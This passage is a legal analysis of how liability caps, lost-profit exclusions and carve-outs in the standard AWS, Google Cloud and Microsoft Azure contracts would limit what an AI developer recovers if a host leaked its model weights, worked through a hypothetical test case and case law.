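# Liability caps and consequential-damages exclusions in the cloud contracts that hold AI model weights

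## What a developer loses if its weights leak, and how contracts limit who pays

Cloud computing contracts usually contain liability caps and consequential-damages exclusions, which are clauses that limit what a company owes when it breaks its promises to a customer. Companies that train frontier AI models keep their most valuable asset, the model weights, on computers that a cloud provider owns and runs. If the weights leaked through the provider's fault, the developer might lose billions of dollars, and these clauses would largely determine how much of that the provider had to pay.

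Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes them as the end product of everything a lab has invested. For many companies the trained model is the whole product, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding models in chip memory, and a competitor with a copy could serve it at almost no extra cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

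A chip needs access to a model's weights to answer a user's question, so the developer must put a copy wherever it rents chips. As *CloakLM* describes, the same weights sit for long periods on rented hardware in shared data centres, in many places at once. Weight custody means holding a developer's weights on computers that someone else owns and runs. The host may be a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud), or a GPU cloud, a smaller provider such as CoreWeave that mainly rents out AI chips. The contracts typically cover weights under a general term, "customer content" or "customer data", which includes whatever the customer stores or runs on the service.

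### What a host can do wrong

An employee of the host might copy the weights, for money or on behalf of a foreign government. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) ranks insiders among the main threats to the models that labs run internally, and a host's staff would be at least as tempted. Careless security might also let an outsider in. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that one small misconfiguration on a hosting platform can open a path to a customer's weights, and that researchers have already got into private models through insecure setups. The host might also lose the weights by deleting or corrupting the file. If the developer has a backup, this is less harmful than theft, because the developer only has to pay to replace the file and no thief can keep using the model.

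The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The nearest thing since then happened at Fireworks AI, a startup that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October 2026 someone used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Fireworks at first reported no sign that the intruder had reached customers' models, but TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes a later update that added "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Later that month an intruder broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted the startup's own machines and reached customer data from there, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Inc. Russia, summarising the company's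 statement of 9 November, lists model weights among the compromised data. None of these accounts suggests that a frontier lab's flagship model was involved. The second breach does show that recovering losses can involve more than one contract. A customer's contract is with Fireworks, and Fireworks would have to recover its own losses from the provider whose systems failed, on whatever terms that provider had given it.

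### How contract damages work

Courts award damages for breach of contract to put the injured party where it would have stood had the other side kept its promise, but the damages do not cover every loss that followed. The limit comes from *Hadley v. Baxendale*, which the English Court of Exchequer decided in 1854. The crankshaft of a mill in Gloucester broke, and the millers paid the carriers Pickford & Co. £2 4s. to take it to Greenwich, where engineers needed it as the pattern for a new one. Through neglect, the carriers delivered it late. The mill stood idle for several extra days, and the millers sued for their lost profits.

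The judges ordered a new trial and set out a two-part rule. A party that breaks a contract owes the loss that arises naturally, in the usual course of things, from that kind of breach. It also owes any further loss that both sides could reasonably have foreseen, when they made the contract, as the probable result of breaking it. To recover unusual losses, the injured party must therefore have made its special circumstances known. The millers failed both parts. Most millers who send off a broken shaft do not lose profits through a delay, since they may have a spare, and the judges assumed that nobody had told the carriers this mill had none. According to the facts printed above the judgment, however, the millers' servant told the clerk that the mill had stopped. A party that knows of an unusual risk can bargain for special terms to deal with it, and the judges thought it unjust to take that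 chance away. This reasoning still explains much of how companies negotiate.

Lawyers commonly call the two branches direct damages and consequential damages. Direct damages compensate for loss that follows naturally from the breach itself. Consequential damages compensate for further loss that depends on the injured party's own circumstances, such as profits lost on other business. For example, if a builder fails to finish renovating a restaurant by 1 June, what the owner pays another builder to finish the job is a direct loss, while the profit on the dinners she could not serve that month is a consequential loss. This example is adapted from *Consequential Damages Indirect Loss Recovery*, a glossary entry by the law firm Barnes Walker.

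The line between direct and consequential damages is not always clear. Adams on Contract Drafting's *Consequential Damages* (2022) notes that some authorities use "consequential" for *Hadley*'s second branch and others for any loss that results only indirectly, and that courts have admitted the term is unclear. Lost profits can be direct or consequential. In *Biotronik A.G. v Conor Medsystems Ireland, Ltd* (2014), a distributor of heart stents sued after the manufacturer withdrew the product. Their contract excluded consequential damages. Over a dissent, the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held that the distributor's lost resale profits were direct because resale was the whole purpose of the contract and the manufacturer's price was a percentage of the distributor's net sales. Lost profits on separate deals with third parties would have been consequential.

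That distinction probably hurts AI developers. Their profits come from their own customers, and a host that charges only for chips and storage gets no share of them. A developer might do better if the host also resells the model for a cut of the revenue. In Silverpop v. Leading Market Technologies, a US appeals court similarly treated the lost value of a leaked mailing list as consequential damages.

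Consequential loss is still recoverable under *Hadley* if the other side knew of the risk. A host that signs a multibillion-dollar contract with an AI lab almost certainly knows what it will be holding and roughly what damage a leak would do. It therefore cannot rely on *Hadley* to limit its liability and relies on the wording of its contract instead.

### Caps, exclusions and the exceptions to them

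An exclusion is a clause that frees one side from paying anything for a kind of loss, such as lost profits. Some clauses exclude all lost profits, direct or indirect. Others mention lost profits only as an example of consequential damages. *Lost Profits May or May Not be Consequential Damages*, a commentary by the law firm Weil, discusses a court that read such a clause narrowly, excluding lost profits only if they were consequential.

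A liability cap sets the most one party can owe the other under the contract, often as a multiple of the fees. A carve-out exempts a kind of breach from the cap, the consequential-damages exclusion, or both. Software customers push for carve-outs for breach of confidentiality, infringement of intellectual property, and gross negligence or wilful misconduct, according to Aber Law Firm's *What Does Your SaaS Agreement Liability Model Look Like?*. Gross negligence is carelessness so serious that many courts will not let a contract excuse it, and a court may also disregard a limit when the wrongdoing was deliberate.

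Vendors resist unlimited liability for security failures, and customers resist treating those failures as ordinary breaches. Mondaq's *Deeper Dive Security Incident Mitigation Strategy* describes the usual compromise, a super-cap, which is a second, higher cap for one kind of breach. Aber Law Firm gives the example of a super-cap of three times the fees, with a cap of one times the fees for everything else. An indemnity is a promise by either party to cover the other's losses, usually from third-party claims. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Liability 101* (2025) notes that cloud providers may insist on an uncapped indemnity from customers for infringement or illegality in the customers' uploaded data.

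An exclusion removes whole kinds of loss, and a cap then limits whatever remains. An English dispute over a failed computer system involved both. The insurer CIS General, later Soteria, had hired IBM to supply the system under a contract that excluded loss of profit, revenue and savings, direct or indirect, even if foreseeable. As 39 Essex Chambers' *Exclusion of claims for wasted expenditure* (2022) recounts, the trial judge found that IBM had wrongfully abandoned the contract and valued the insurer's wasted spending at £122 million. She awarded none of it because she regarded wasted spending as a form of lost profit. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the clause did not mention wasted spending, and the judges required clear words to take so valuable a right from a customer. The exclusion therefore did not bar the claim, but the cap limited it to just over £80 million, according to Travers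 Smith's *Liability for lost profits and wasted expenditure*.

### The test case

Cloud contracts vary so much that comparing them fairly requires applying each one to the same facts. The figures here are all assumed round numbers and don't describe any particular company.

| Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|
| Developer's payments to its host | $10 billion a year |
| Part of that for the storage service that holds the weights | $50 million a year |
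| Cost of training the model | $2 billion |
| Future profits the developer loses through the leak | $20 billion |
| Investigation and repair after the leak | $30 million |

The leak happens in one of two ways. In version A, an employee of the host copies the weights on purpose. In version B, an outsider gets in through the host's careless security. The losses are the same, but many carve-outs depend on the degree of fault. Version A involves a deliberate act, though the host will argue that the employee was acting for himself, not the company. In version B, whether those carve-outs apply depends largely on how careless the host was.

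The $2 billion training cost is probably the developer's weakest claim. Under English law, according to 39 Essex Chambers, a claimant must choose between lost profits and wasted spending. Wasted spending means money spent in the expectation that the other side would perform. A developer trains a model to sell access to it, and it still has the model after a leak. The training cost would matter much more if the host had destroyed the only copy.

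That leaves the $20 billion and the $30 million. If the first is consequential and the second direct, and the developer can prove both, its recovery depends on the clauses like this:

| Contract terms | Most the developer recovers |
|---|---|
| No cap and no exclusion | $20.03 billion |
| Cap of one year's total fees, no exclusion | $10 billion |
| Cap of one year's storage fees, no exclusion | $50 million |
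| Lost profits excluded, no cap | $30 million |
| Lost profits excluded, cap of one year's storage fees | $30 million |
| Lost profits excluded, super-cap of three years' total fees | $30 million |
| Carve-out from both the cap and the exclusion | $20.03 billion |

A super-cap of $30 billion would not increase the developer's recovery here as long as the exclusion stands. Password Protected's *Considerations in Drafting Limitations of Liability for Data Breaches* (2015) therefore suggests a super-cap that limits every category of loss and excludes none, or a list of costs that both sides accept as recoverable. Without such a list, the developer might not recover even the full $30 million, because a court might classify some of the breach cleanup costs as consequential. The assumption about proof also favors the developer. In New York, a party claiming profits lost on other business must show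 with reasonable certainty both that the breach caused the loss and how large it was. The host's lawyers could easily challenge a forecast of an AI company's profits years ahead, in a market that changes every few months.

### The arguments over caps

Providers defend caps mainly by arguing that greater liability would raise prices. If the chance of a leak were one in a hundred each year, the fair premium for insuring a $20 billion loss would be $200 million, four times what the developer in the test case pays for storage. Norton Rose Fulbright observes that suppliers resist any cap out of proportion to their revenue and margin. A cloud provider also serves many customers from the same systems, so one flaw can harm many of them at once, and an insurer would find it hard to spread those losses.

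In *EVRA Corp. v. Swiss Bank Corp* (1982), a bank failed to carry out a wire transfer, and its customer, a scrap-metal dealer, lost the charter of a ship. The Seventh Circuit, a US appeals court, refused to make the bank pay the dealer's lost profits, because the bank had no way of knowing how much depended on that one payment, whereas the dealer knew and could have taken precautions. A cloud provider with thousands of customers, who store everything from holiday photos to drug formulas, is in much the same position as the bank.

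A host that has negotiated a custom deal with a frontier lab knows what the files are, and it alone can vet its staff and secure its buildings. Norton Rose Fulbright advises that risk should fall on the party best able to reduce it, and that caps should be high enough to make performing the contract worthwhile. A $50 million cap would limit the host's liability in the test case to 0.5% of what the developer pays it each year, which gives it little reason to spend heavily on security.

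Providers can argue that a leak would ruin their reputation whatever the contract's terms, and for a hyperscaler this may well be a stronger incentive to protect the weights than liability. The argument is somewhat weaker under a take-or-pay contract, which commits the customer to pay for a fixed amount of service whether or not it uses it, because the developer may have to keep paying the host that let its weights leak. Harm to the host's reputation also doesn't compensate the developer. Unlimited liability, however, is worth only what the host can pay, and a $20 billion judgment could bankrupt a smaller GPU cloud long before the developer collected its money.

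Some of the harm from a leak falls on people who are not parties to the contract. Thieves could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and pass it on, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that a country could lose years of technological advantage through theft. Contract damages are based on the developer's loss, so even a host with no liability cap would not have to pay for all the harm.

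## The AWS Customer Agreement

Anyone who opens an account with Amazon Web Services accepts the AWS Customer Agreement, a standard contract that AWS (2026) publishes on its website. A lab that spends billions of dollars a year on computing has probably negotiated changes to it, but the standard text shows what a developer gets without bargaining. AWS can amend the text at any time by posting a new version. It updated the agreement on 1 June 2026, and two later versions in August did not change the liability clauses. The first August version changed only the rule for assigning a customer to a country and the layout of some tables, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The second also changed the layout, according to ConductAtlas' *AWS Customer Agreement* (2026).

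The Service Terms, a separate document, add rules for particular AWS services and override the agreement where the two conflict. AWS (2026) updated the Service Terms on 11 May.

The agreement defines "Your Content" as the software, data, text, audio, video and images that a customer transfers to AWS, and any results the customer computes from them there. Model weights therefore qualify whether the developer uploaded a finished file or trained the model on AWS's own chips.

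### What AWS promises about a customer's content

In section 1.3, AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help you secure Your Content" against both accidents and unlawful acts such as theft. The words "help you" imply that security is the customer's task, with AWS assisting. AWS promises effort, so a leak alone does not break the promise. The developer has to show that AWS's precautions fell short of what was reasonable, and AWS would hold most of the evidence. Under the Service Terms, customers who rent AWS servers waive any right of physical access to the machines.

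Section 1.4 is firmer because its commitments don't depend on what is reasonable. AWS agrees not to access or use the customer's content except as necessary to run the services or obey the law. Unless the law requires it, AWS also agrees not to disclose the content to any government or third party, or move it out of the regions the customer chose.

In version A of the test case, where an employee of the host copies the weights on purpose, the developer would rely on section 1.4. AWS would reply that "we" means the company, and that the employee was acting for himself. The developer could answer that a company acts only through its people and that AWS gave the employee the access he abused. It is hard to predict which argument would win. In version B, where careless security lets an outsider in, AWS has not accessed or disclosed anything, so the claim rests mainly on section 1.3. If the intruder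 worked for a foreign state, AWS might also invoke section 11.3, which excuses failures from causes beyond its reasonable control, including acts of government and war. That defence looks weak if ordinary care would have kept the intruder out.

Section 2.3 also makes the customer responsible for configuring the services properly and for protecting and backing up its content, which might include encrypting it. Under section 2.1, AWS isn't responsible for unauthorised access to the customer's account unless AWS's breach of the agreement caused it. After a leak, AWS and the customer would probably argue first about whose carelessness let the thief in. If the thief used a password stolen from the customer, the customer would probably bear the whole loss. Encryption helps the customer's case only up to a point, because chips ordinarily need the decrypted weights to run the model.

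In section 8, AWS supplies everything "as is" and disclaims all warranties, including any warranty that content will be secure. Section 1.3 expressly leaves that disclaimer intact, so AWS could argue that its promise there to take reasonable measures has almost no force. The developer would reply that a warranty is an assurance about the state of the service, whereas section 1.3 is a promise to do something, and that AWS's reading would make the promise pointless. The developer's reading seems better, and under it AWS owes reasonable precautions even though it doesn't guarantee that the weights are safe.

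### The losses that section 9.1 excludes

If the developer proves a breach, section 9.1 determines which losses count. It frees each side from liability to the other for four groups of loss:

- indirect, incidental, special, consequential or exemplary damages
- "the value of your content"
- loss of profits, revenues, customers, opportunities or goodwill
- unavailability of the services, apart from the credits AWS gives for downtime

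The exclusion applies under any legal theory, even if one side warned the other that the loss was possible. An AI lab would therefore gain nothing here by telling AWS exactly what it was storing, although the rule in *Hadley v. Baxendale* encourages such disclosure.

The agreement excludes lost profits as a separate category, so it makes no difference whether they are direct or consequential. The stent distributor in *Biotronik*, whose lost resale profits counted as direct damages, could not have recovered them under AWS's wording. Neither could a developer whose model AWS resold for a share of the revenue, if this wording governed the resale.

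The agreement also excludes liability for "the value of your content". Without this exclusion, a developer that cannot recover lost profits might claim the fall in value of the model weights it stored with AWS as a direct loss, much as the owner of goods ruined in a warehouse may claim what they were worth. An expert might estimate the weights' value from what a buyer would pay for them or what they cost to train. The exclusion bars this claim whether or not an arbitrator would call the loss direct.

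The exclusion for the value of lost content fits destruction better than theft. If AWS deleted the only copy of the model in the test case, the $2 billion training cost would be an obvious measure of the lost content's value, and the exclusion would probably bar recovery of that amount. AWS would also point out that the developer should have kept a backup. After a theft, the developer still has the file and has lost only exclusive possession of it. The developer could argue that secrecy is separate from value, but secrecy is much of what makes the weights valuable. Even if the argument succeeded, the loss would still look like lost revenue or lost opportunity, which section 9.1 also excludes.

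Section 9.1 doesn't mention wasted spending. The insurer's claim against IBM survived in the English Court of Appeal because the exclusion in that contract didn't mention it either. A developer could make the same argument to recover the $2 billion it spent on training, but an English ruling doesn't bind an American arbitrator, and AWS would also argue that the cost of making content is one measure of its value.

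That leaves the $30 million for investigation and repair, and AWS could dispute even this. American lawyers use "incidental damages" for the reasonable costs of dealing with a breach, such as inspecting faulty goods or arranging a replacement. AWS could argue that hiring investigators after a leak is such a cost. If it won that argument, the developer might recover only the difference in value between the service it paid for and the less secure one it received. The agreement has no list of recoverable cleanup costs that would settle the question.

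### Which fees count towards the cap

Section 9.2 caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid "for the services that gave rise to the liability" in the 12 months before the liability arose. AWS defines "Service" as each of the services it makes available. Amazon Simple Storage Service, which stores files, and Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), which rents out servers, are different services with separate charges.

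In the test case, the developer loses $20 billion in future profits wherever the thief copies the weights, but the cap depends on which service gave rise to the liability. If he copies them from storage, AWS can argue that only the storage service did, which would cap its liability at $50 million. If he copies them from a rented server while the model is running, the cap would be based on the server fees, which could be most of the $10 billion the developer pays each year.

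The developer would argue that the cap should be based on its whole AWS bill. Section 9.2 refers to "services" in the plural, and the developer would say that a leak arises from the whole arrangement because a lab stores its weights in order to load them onto chips. The AWS Service Terms also state that using one service may require using another. AWS would reply that if the whole bill counted, Section 9.2 would not need to mention the services that gave rise to the liability. AWS's reading fits the text better. The developer's best argument probably depends on how the theft happened. If an intruder broke into a server and used it to reach the storage system, both services played a part, and the fees for both should count.

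The cap could also be lower than $50 million. The weakness might lie in Identity and Access Management, the AWS service that controls who can open what. This service has its own section in the Service Terms, and AWS does not charge for it. Read literally, the agreement would set a cap of zero for a leak that arose from this service alone. An arbitrator would probably avoid that result by finding that the storage service was also involved. For beta services, which AWS offers before general release, the Service Terms cap liability at what the customer paid for the beta in the previous 12 months. AWS advises customers not to process sensitive data on beta services, so a developer that tried one out with its real weights would be in a poor position to recover its losses.

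The cap counts only fees paid in the 12 months before the liability arose, which hurts fast-growing customers. Money that a developer has committed to spend in later years doesn't count, and a developer that moved to AWS three months before a theft has a cap based on only three months of fees. If a thief took the weights in January and the developer found out in December, AWS would argue that the liability arose in January and that the previous year's smaller bills set the cap. The cap also applies to "aggregate" liability, so a single cap might cover two leaks combined.

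The cap limits liability "under this agreement", whereas the exclusions apply to any cause of action. A developer suing for negligence or misuse of trade secrets could therefore argue that the cap does not apply to those claims. That argument might raise the limit, but the developer still couldn't recover the excluded losses.

### The exceptions, and what they leave out

Section 9 has three exceptions: the payment obligations in section 7, the fees the customer owes, and any liability that the law does not allow a contract to limit. The standard terms for American customers have none of the usual carve-outs, such as breach of confidentiality or gross negligence, and no super-cap for security failures.

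Section 11.9 requires the customer to protect AWS's confidential information, but AWS makes no matching promise beyond its undertakings in sections 1.3 and 1.4. A developer that negotiated a carve-out from section 9 for "breach of confidentiality" might therefore gain nothing from it unless it also negotiated a confidentiality clause that covered its weights.

AWS's payments under the indemnities in Section 7 have no cap, but AWS indemnifies customers only against claims by third parties that its services infringe their intellectual property. AWS defends the customer against such a claim and pays any judgment or settlement. The indemnity doesn't cover profits a developer loses after a leak, because no third party is suing for them. It also doesn't cover lawsuits by the developer's customers over the leak, because those would allege poor security. AWS's *What's Changed* (2026), a log of amendments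 since 2015, dates the uncapped protection for infringement claims to June 2017. No entry announces anything similar for security failures.

The customer's indemnity is much wider than AWS's. Under section 7.1, the customer must cover AWS's losses from third-party claims about the customer's use of the services, again without a cap. If criminals used the stolen model to defraud people and the victims sued AWS for letting it leak, AWS might ask the developer to reimburse it. That would be hard to justify if AWS had caused the leak, and the indemnity applies only as far as the law permits, but the American terms have no express exception for AWS's own fault.

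The developer also couldn't withhold fees while it pursued a claim against AWS over a leak, because section 3.1 requires payment "without setoff or counterclaim". It could end the agreement, but under the AWS Service Terms it would still owe the full price of servers it had reserved for a fixed term, and blocks of AI chip time are non-refundable.

The remaining exception depends on the law, and an American customer would have to rely on whatever Washington State law provides for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. For customers in the European Union, section 11.15(e) provides that neither the exclusions nor the cap will limit a party's liability for its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A lab in Paris could therefore claim its full loss in version A if it showed that the misconduct was AWS's and not just the employee's. A lab in London contracts with the same Luxembourg company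 but doesn't get this exception, because Britain is outside the EU. Japanese customers have a weaker version, under which the cap rises only by the minimum needed to satisfy Japanese public policy.

### The test case under the standard terms

The table assumes that the developer proves a breach, that it can prove its losses, and that its $30 million of cleanup costs count as direct damages.

| Situation | Cap of $50 million (storage fees) | Cap of $10 billion (all fees) |
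|---|---|---|
| US customer, section 9 applies in full | $30 million | $30 million |
| US customer, the law sets aside the exclusions but not the cap | $50 million | $10 billion |
| US customer, the law sets aside both | $20.03 billion | $20.03 billion |
| EU customer, gross negligence or wilful misconduct by AWS | $20.03 billion | $20.03 billion |

If section 9 applies in full, the developer recovers its $30 million in cleanup costs, about 0.15% of its loss, under both version A and version B. Section 9.1 excludes the $20 billion of lost profits before the cap applies, so raising the cap from $50 million to $10 billion changes nothing. The lower cap would matter only if the cleanup cost more than $50 million. If AWS persuaded the arbitrator that the cleanup costs were incidental, the developer might recover little or nothing.

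Which fees count matters only if the exclusions fail and the cap survives. An arbitrator might reach that result by deciding that the exclusions left the customer without a real remedy but that a year's fees were a reasonable limit. The two readings of section 9.2 would then differ by $9.95 billion.

To escape the limits altogether, the developer would probably have to show that the theft counts as AWS's own act under version A, or that AWS's security was grossly careless under version B.

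### What the Service Terms add

The Service Terms prevail over the agreement, so a sentence in them could change these results. AWS promises in these terms to defend customers against claims that the output of certain Amazon AI services infringes someone's intellectual property, with no damages cap on what it pays. The promise covers output from Amazon's own models and products, so it does not help a developer whose separate model leaks. ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms* (2026) reports that a later revision added another service to the indemnified list and renumbered part of the terms.

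Other clauses cover stored models that customers have adapted with their own data on Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies. AWS promises the customer exclusive use of the adapted model and agrees not to access it except as needed to run the service or obey the law. It makes a similar promise about customised versions of Nova, Amazon's own family of models. These clauses add little to section 1.4 and provide no separate remedy, so the ordinary exclusions and cap would apply to a breach.

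The Service Terms also prohibit customers from extracting the weights of Amazon's AI services. Because section 9 limits both sides' liability, a customer that broke this rule could invoke the cap and the exclusion of lost profits against Amazon. The customer could not rely on the exclusion of the value of content, which covers only the customer's own content.

AWS makes a stronger promise about the Nitro System, the hardware and software on which it runs many of its servers. It states that its staff have no access to customers' content on Nitro servers, and no technical means of reading or copying it there or on encrypted disks attached to them. If an employee copied weights from such a server, the developer could point to this clear statement, and the disclaimer in section 8 could not easily override it, because the Service Terms prevail. The statement does not mention Amazon Simple Storage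 Service, however, so a developer whose weights leaked from there would have to rely on the general promises. The Nitro promise would make a breach easier to prove, but it would not increase the damages.

Some of the Service Terms move risk to the customer. A developer that hires AWS consultants is responsible for keeping them out of its production systems, which could matter in version A if the thief was a consultant the developer had let in. AWS also sells a security incident response service, but it accepts no liability for damages that arise because a customer did not follow its recommendations or was slow to approve an action.

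AWS lifts the liability limits in its own favour for one kind of data spill. AWS Diode moves data between regions with different levels of government classification. A customer that sends data to a region with the wrong classification must pay Amazon's costs of removing it, and those costs are exempt from every limitation of liability in the customer's agreements with AWS. A developer whose weights leaked would want the same exemption for its own cleanup costs.

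### Governing law and disputes

Customers in the United States contract with Amazon Web Services, Inc., and Washington State law governs the agreement. Customers must take disputes to binding arbitration under the commercial rules of the American Arbitration Association, after sending a letter that describes the claim. The arbitrator can award the same damages as a court but must follow the terms of the agreement, so section 9 still applies. The losing side can appeal to another arbitration panel, but court review is limited. Either side can still go to court for an order against misuse of intellectual property. A developer might want such an order to stop someone using its weights, but it would have to go to arbitration to recover money from AWS.

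For a lab in the EU, Luxembourg law applies and the courts of Luxembourg City hear disputes. The lab therefore gets a public court as well as the exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

Arbitration hearings are usually private, and an award normally binds only the parties to it. Two American developers with identical leaks might get different rulings on whether the cap is based on the storage bill or the whole bill. AWS would know both outcomes, but the developers might not hear of each other's cases.

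## The standard terms of Microsoft and Google

Microsoft and Google cap their liability at about a year's fees and exclude lost profits, much as AWS does. Unlike AWS, both lift those limits when one party violates the other's intellectual property rights. Model weights are probably intellectual property, so a developer whose weights leaked from Google's or Microsoft's computers could try to use this exception to recover its whole loss. Its chances would be fair if the host itself took or used the weights, but poor if the host only failed to guard them.

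### What Google promises

The Google Cloud Terms of Service bind customers who accept them online. Customers that have signed an offline version are bound by that contract instead, and these probably include most frontier developers that rent from Google. The wording discussed here is from the version dated 13 October 2025 (Google Cloud, 2025). Google has revised the terms several times since, apparently without changing section 12, which limits liability. Google Cloud's change log lists no later changes to that section up to June 2026. ConductAtlas found six new or altered sentences in the version of 2 September, mostly about billing and suspension, and none in section 12. For the version of 12 October 2026, it reports new restrictions on AI agents and a slightly wider customer indemnity, but no change to the limits.

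Google defines "Customer Data" as the data a customer provides through the services and anything the customer uses the services to derive from it, so the term covers weights, as AWS's definition of content does. In section 5.2, Google promises to access customer data only as its Cloud Data Processing Addendum allows, and to maintain "technical, organisational and physical measures" to protect it.

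Google also treats customer data as the customer's confidential information, which AWS doesn't do. Section 7.1 requires Google to take reasonable care against disclosure and to "ensure" that employees and contractors who receive the information use it only for the purposes of the agreement. The second promise helps the developer in version A of the test case, where an employee of the host copies the weights on purpose. If Google gave the employee access to investigate a suspected breach of its usage rules, as section 3.1 permits, and he copied the weights for himself, Google broke its promise however carefully it had vetted him. In version B, where an outsider gets in through careless security, the developer has to show that Google fell short of reasonable care or of the measures it had promised.

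### How Google limits what it pays

Section 12.1 of Google's terms excludes "indirect, consequential, special, incidental or punitive damages" and, separately, "lost revenues, profits, savings or goodwill". As under the AWS agreement, the exclusion covers direct lost profits too, even if the developer warned the provider of the risk. Google defines "Liability" to include negligence, so a developer suing for negligence would face the same limits as one suing for breach of contract, whereas the AWS cap covers only liability under the agreement.

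Unlike AWS, Google does not exclude "the value of your content", so a developer could claim the fall in the weights' market value as a direct loss. Google would answer that this is in substance a claim for lost profits, because a buyer pays for weights for the profits they will bring. That answer is persuasive against a $20 billion claim based on forecast earnings. It is less persuasive against a claim based on what a rival would have paid for the weights the day before the theft, although the two sums may be close.

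Google's cap, in section 12.2, is the fees the customer paid "during the 12-month period before the event giving rise to Liability". Google divides its products into four families and counts the fees for the whole family involved. One family, Google Cloud Platform, includes both storage and rented servers. In the test case the cap would therefore be about $10 billion whether the thief copied the weights from a disk or a running server, assuming the developer spends all its money on that family. Under the AWS agreement that difference could move the cap from $50 million to $10 billion.

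Google caps its liability at $5,000 for free services and software. If the weights leaked through a weakness in a free tool, Google could try to invoke this lower cap. The developer would reply that the leak also arose from the storage or servers it paid for.

Section 12.3 then lists the liabilities that nothing in the agreement "excludes or limits":

- fraud or fraudulent misrepresentation
- the indemnities in section 13
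- a party's "infringement of the other party's Intellectual Property Rights"
- payment obligations
- matters for which the law does not allow a limit

An earlier version of Google Cloud's terms had the same five items, so the intellectual-property exception isn't new. The list omits breach of confidentiality, failures of data security and gross negligence, so Google's firm promise about its employees makes a breach easier to prove but doesn't change the damages. The last item brings in Californian law, which governs the contract for most American customers and generally does not let a party exempt itself from liability for wilfully injuring another.

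Two other clauses matter after a leak. The customer indemnifies Google against third-party claims that arise from customer data, except to the extent that a claim arises from Google's own breach (section 13.3). The American AWS terms lack this exception. Section 4.2 lets Google suspend the services if it suspects that an outsider has gained access. A developer whose weights leaked could also lose access to its cloud services for a time, and the revenue it lost during the suspension would fall under the exclusion.

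A developer must give Google 30 days to cure a breach before ending the contract for that reason, even though a leak of model weights cannot be cured. According to ConductAtlas's comparison, Google has been able since September 2026 to end the contract immediately if it reasonably decides that a customer's breach is incurable. The customer has no equivalent right. It can end the agreement for convenience, but it remains bound by any spending commitments.

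### Microsoft's two contracts

Microsoft offers cloud services under more than one standard contract. An older one, the Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement, was last updated in March 2019 and remains on the website of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft describes its newer standard contract, the Microsoft Customer Agreement, as a simplified purchase agreement that customers accept online.

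Section 6 of the 2019 agreement limits each party's total liability to "direct damages up to the amount paid" for the online service in the 12 months before the claim arose. The total for any online service also can't exceed what the customer paid for it "during the Subscription". The agreement treats "Microsoft Azure Services" as something a customer subscribes to as a whole, which supports a cap of $10 billion in the test case. Microsoft would argue that storage is a separate service, which would lower the cap to $50 million.

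Pay-as-you-go customers face a further risk because their subscriptions renew automatically each month. Under section 2, each renewal ends the agreement and replaces it with the terms then on Microsoft's website. Microsoft could argue that only the fees since the latest renewal count toward the cap. In the test case, one month's storage fees come to about $4.2 million, less than the $30 million the developer spends on investigation and repair. The developer would answer that a renewed subscription is still the same subscription, and that a 12-month period would be pointless if it restarted every month. The developer probably has the better argument, but the liability clause does not settle the question.

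The exclusion covers indirect, incidental and consequential damages, lost profits, lost revenue, business interruption and "loss of business information", even if the party knew that such losses were possible. Weights are business information in the ordinary sense, but "loss of business information" describes deletion better than theft, as does AWS's exclusion for the value of content.

Microsoft makes few promises about security in this contract. It accepts no obligations for customer data beyond those it expressly states, and its only warranty for online services is that they will meet their service levels. A developer would base its claim on the Data Protection Addendum. According to Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms*, the addendum sets out each side's duties on the security of customer data and prevails over conflicting terms. That priority wouldn't remove the cap, because a duty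 to protect data doesn't conflict with a limit on the damages for breaching it.

The 2019 agreement lifts its limits in two cases: each side's duty to defend the other against certain third-party claims, and "violation of the other's intellectual property rights". It has no exception for breach of confidentiality. A developer that left after a leak could also owe the price for the rest of its term. This applies if its Azure subscription is for more than one month and it leaves after the first 30 days, and the termination clause has no exception for a breach by Microsoft.

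For subscription products, Microsoft's Customer Agreement limits liability for "any incident giving rise to a claim" to what the customer paid for the product in the previous 12 months, according to the wording reproduced by Law Insider, a library of contract clauses. Two separate leaks might therefore each have their own cap, whereas AWS could apply one cap to both. As with AWS, it is unclear whether storage counts as a "product" by itself.

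### When confidential information is also customer data

Many contracts remove the limits for breach of confidentiality. The Customer Agreement appears to lift them for breach of confidentiality and for violation of the other party's intellectual property rights, but to keep them for confidentiality claims that relate to customer data, which includes weights stored on Azure. The limits would therefore still apply if Microsoft's staff leaked a developer's model, although the developer could claim its full loss if they leaked a memo it had sent them about its plans.

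A cloud provider holds very little of its customers' confidential information apart from the data they store with it. Without such a clause, nearly every security failure would therefore be a confidentiality breach, and the cap would rarely apply to the kind of accident that worries Microsoft most.

Weights are also intellectual property, if the law protects them at all, and the intellectual-property exception then conflicts with the restriction on customer data. Microsoft would argue that the restriction is more specific and should govern. Much of what customers store has some legal protection, since even an ordinary business letter is protected by copyright, so the restriction would achieve very little if leaks of protected material escaped the limits through the exception.

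The developer would answer that the restriction applies only to the confidentiality exception. The intellectual-property exception is listed separately and does not mention customer data, although Microsoft could have written it to do so. Courts also tend to read an unclear standard contract against the company that drafted it, although they apply that rule less readily when both sides have expert lawyers.

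Both arguments can be right, because they concern different wrongs. If the developer complains that Microsoft didn't protect the weights, the complaint is about data security, and the restriction should govern. If it complains that Microsoft took or used the weights, the complaint would exist even without a contract, and the intellectual-property exception should govern. To escape the limits, a developer must therefore show that Microsoft itself violated its intellectual-property rights, not just that it failed to protect the weights. The same applies to Google under Google's terms.

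### Whether a leak infringes the developer's rights

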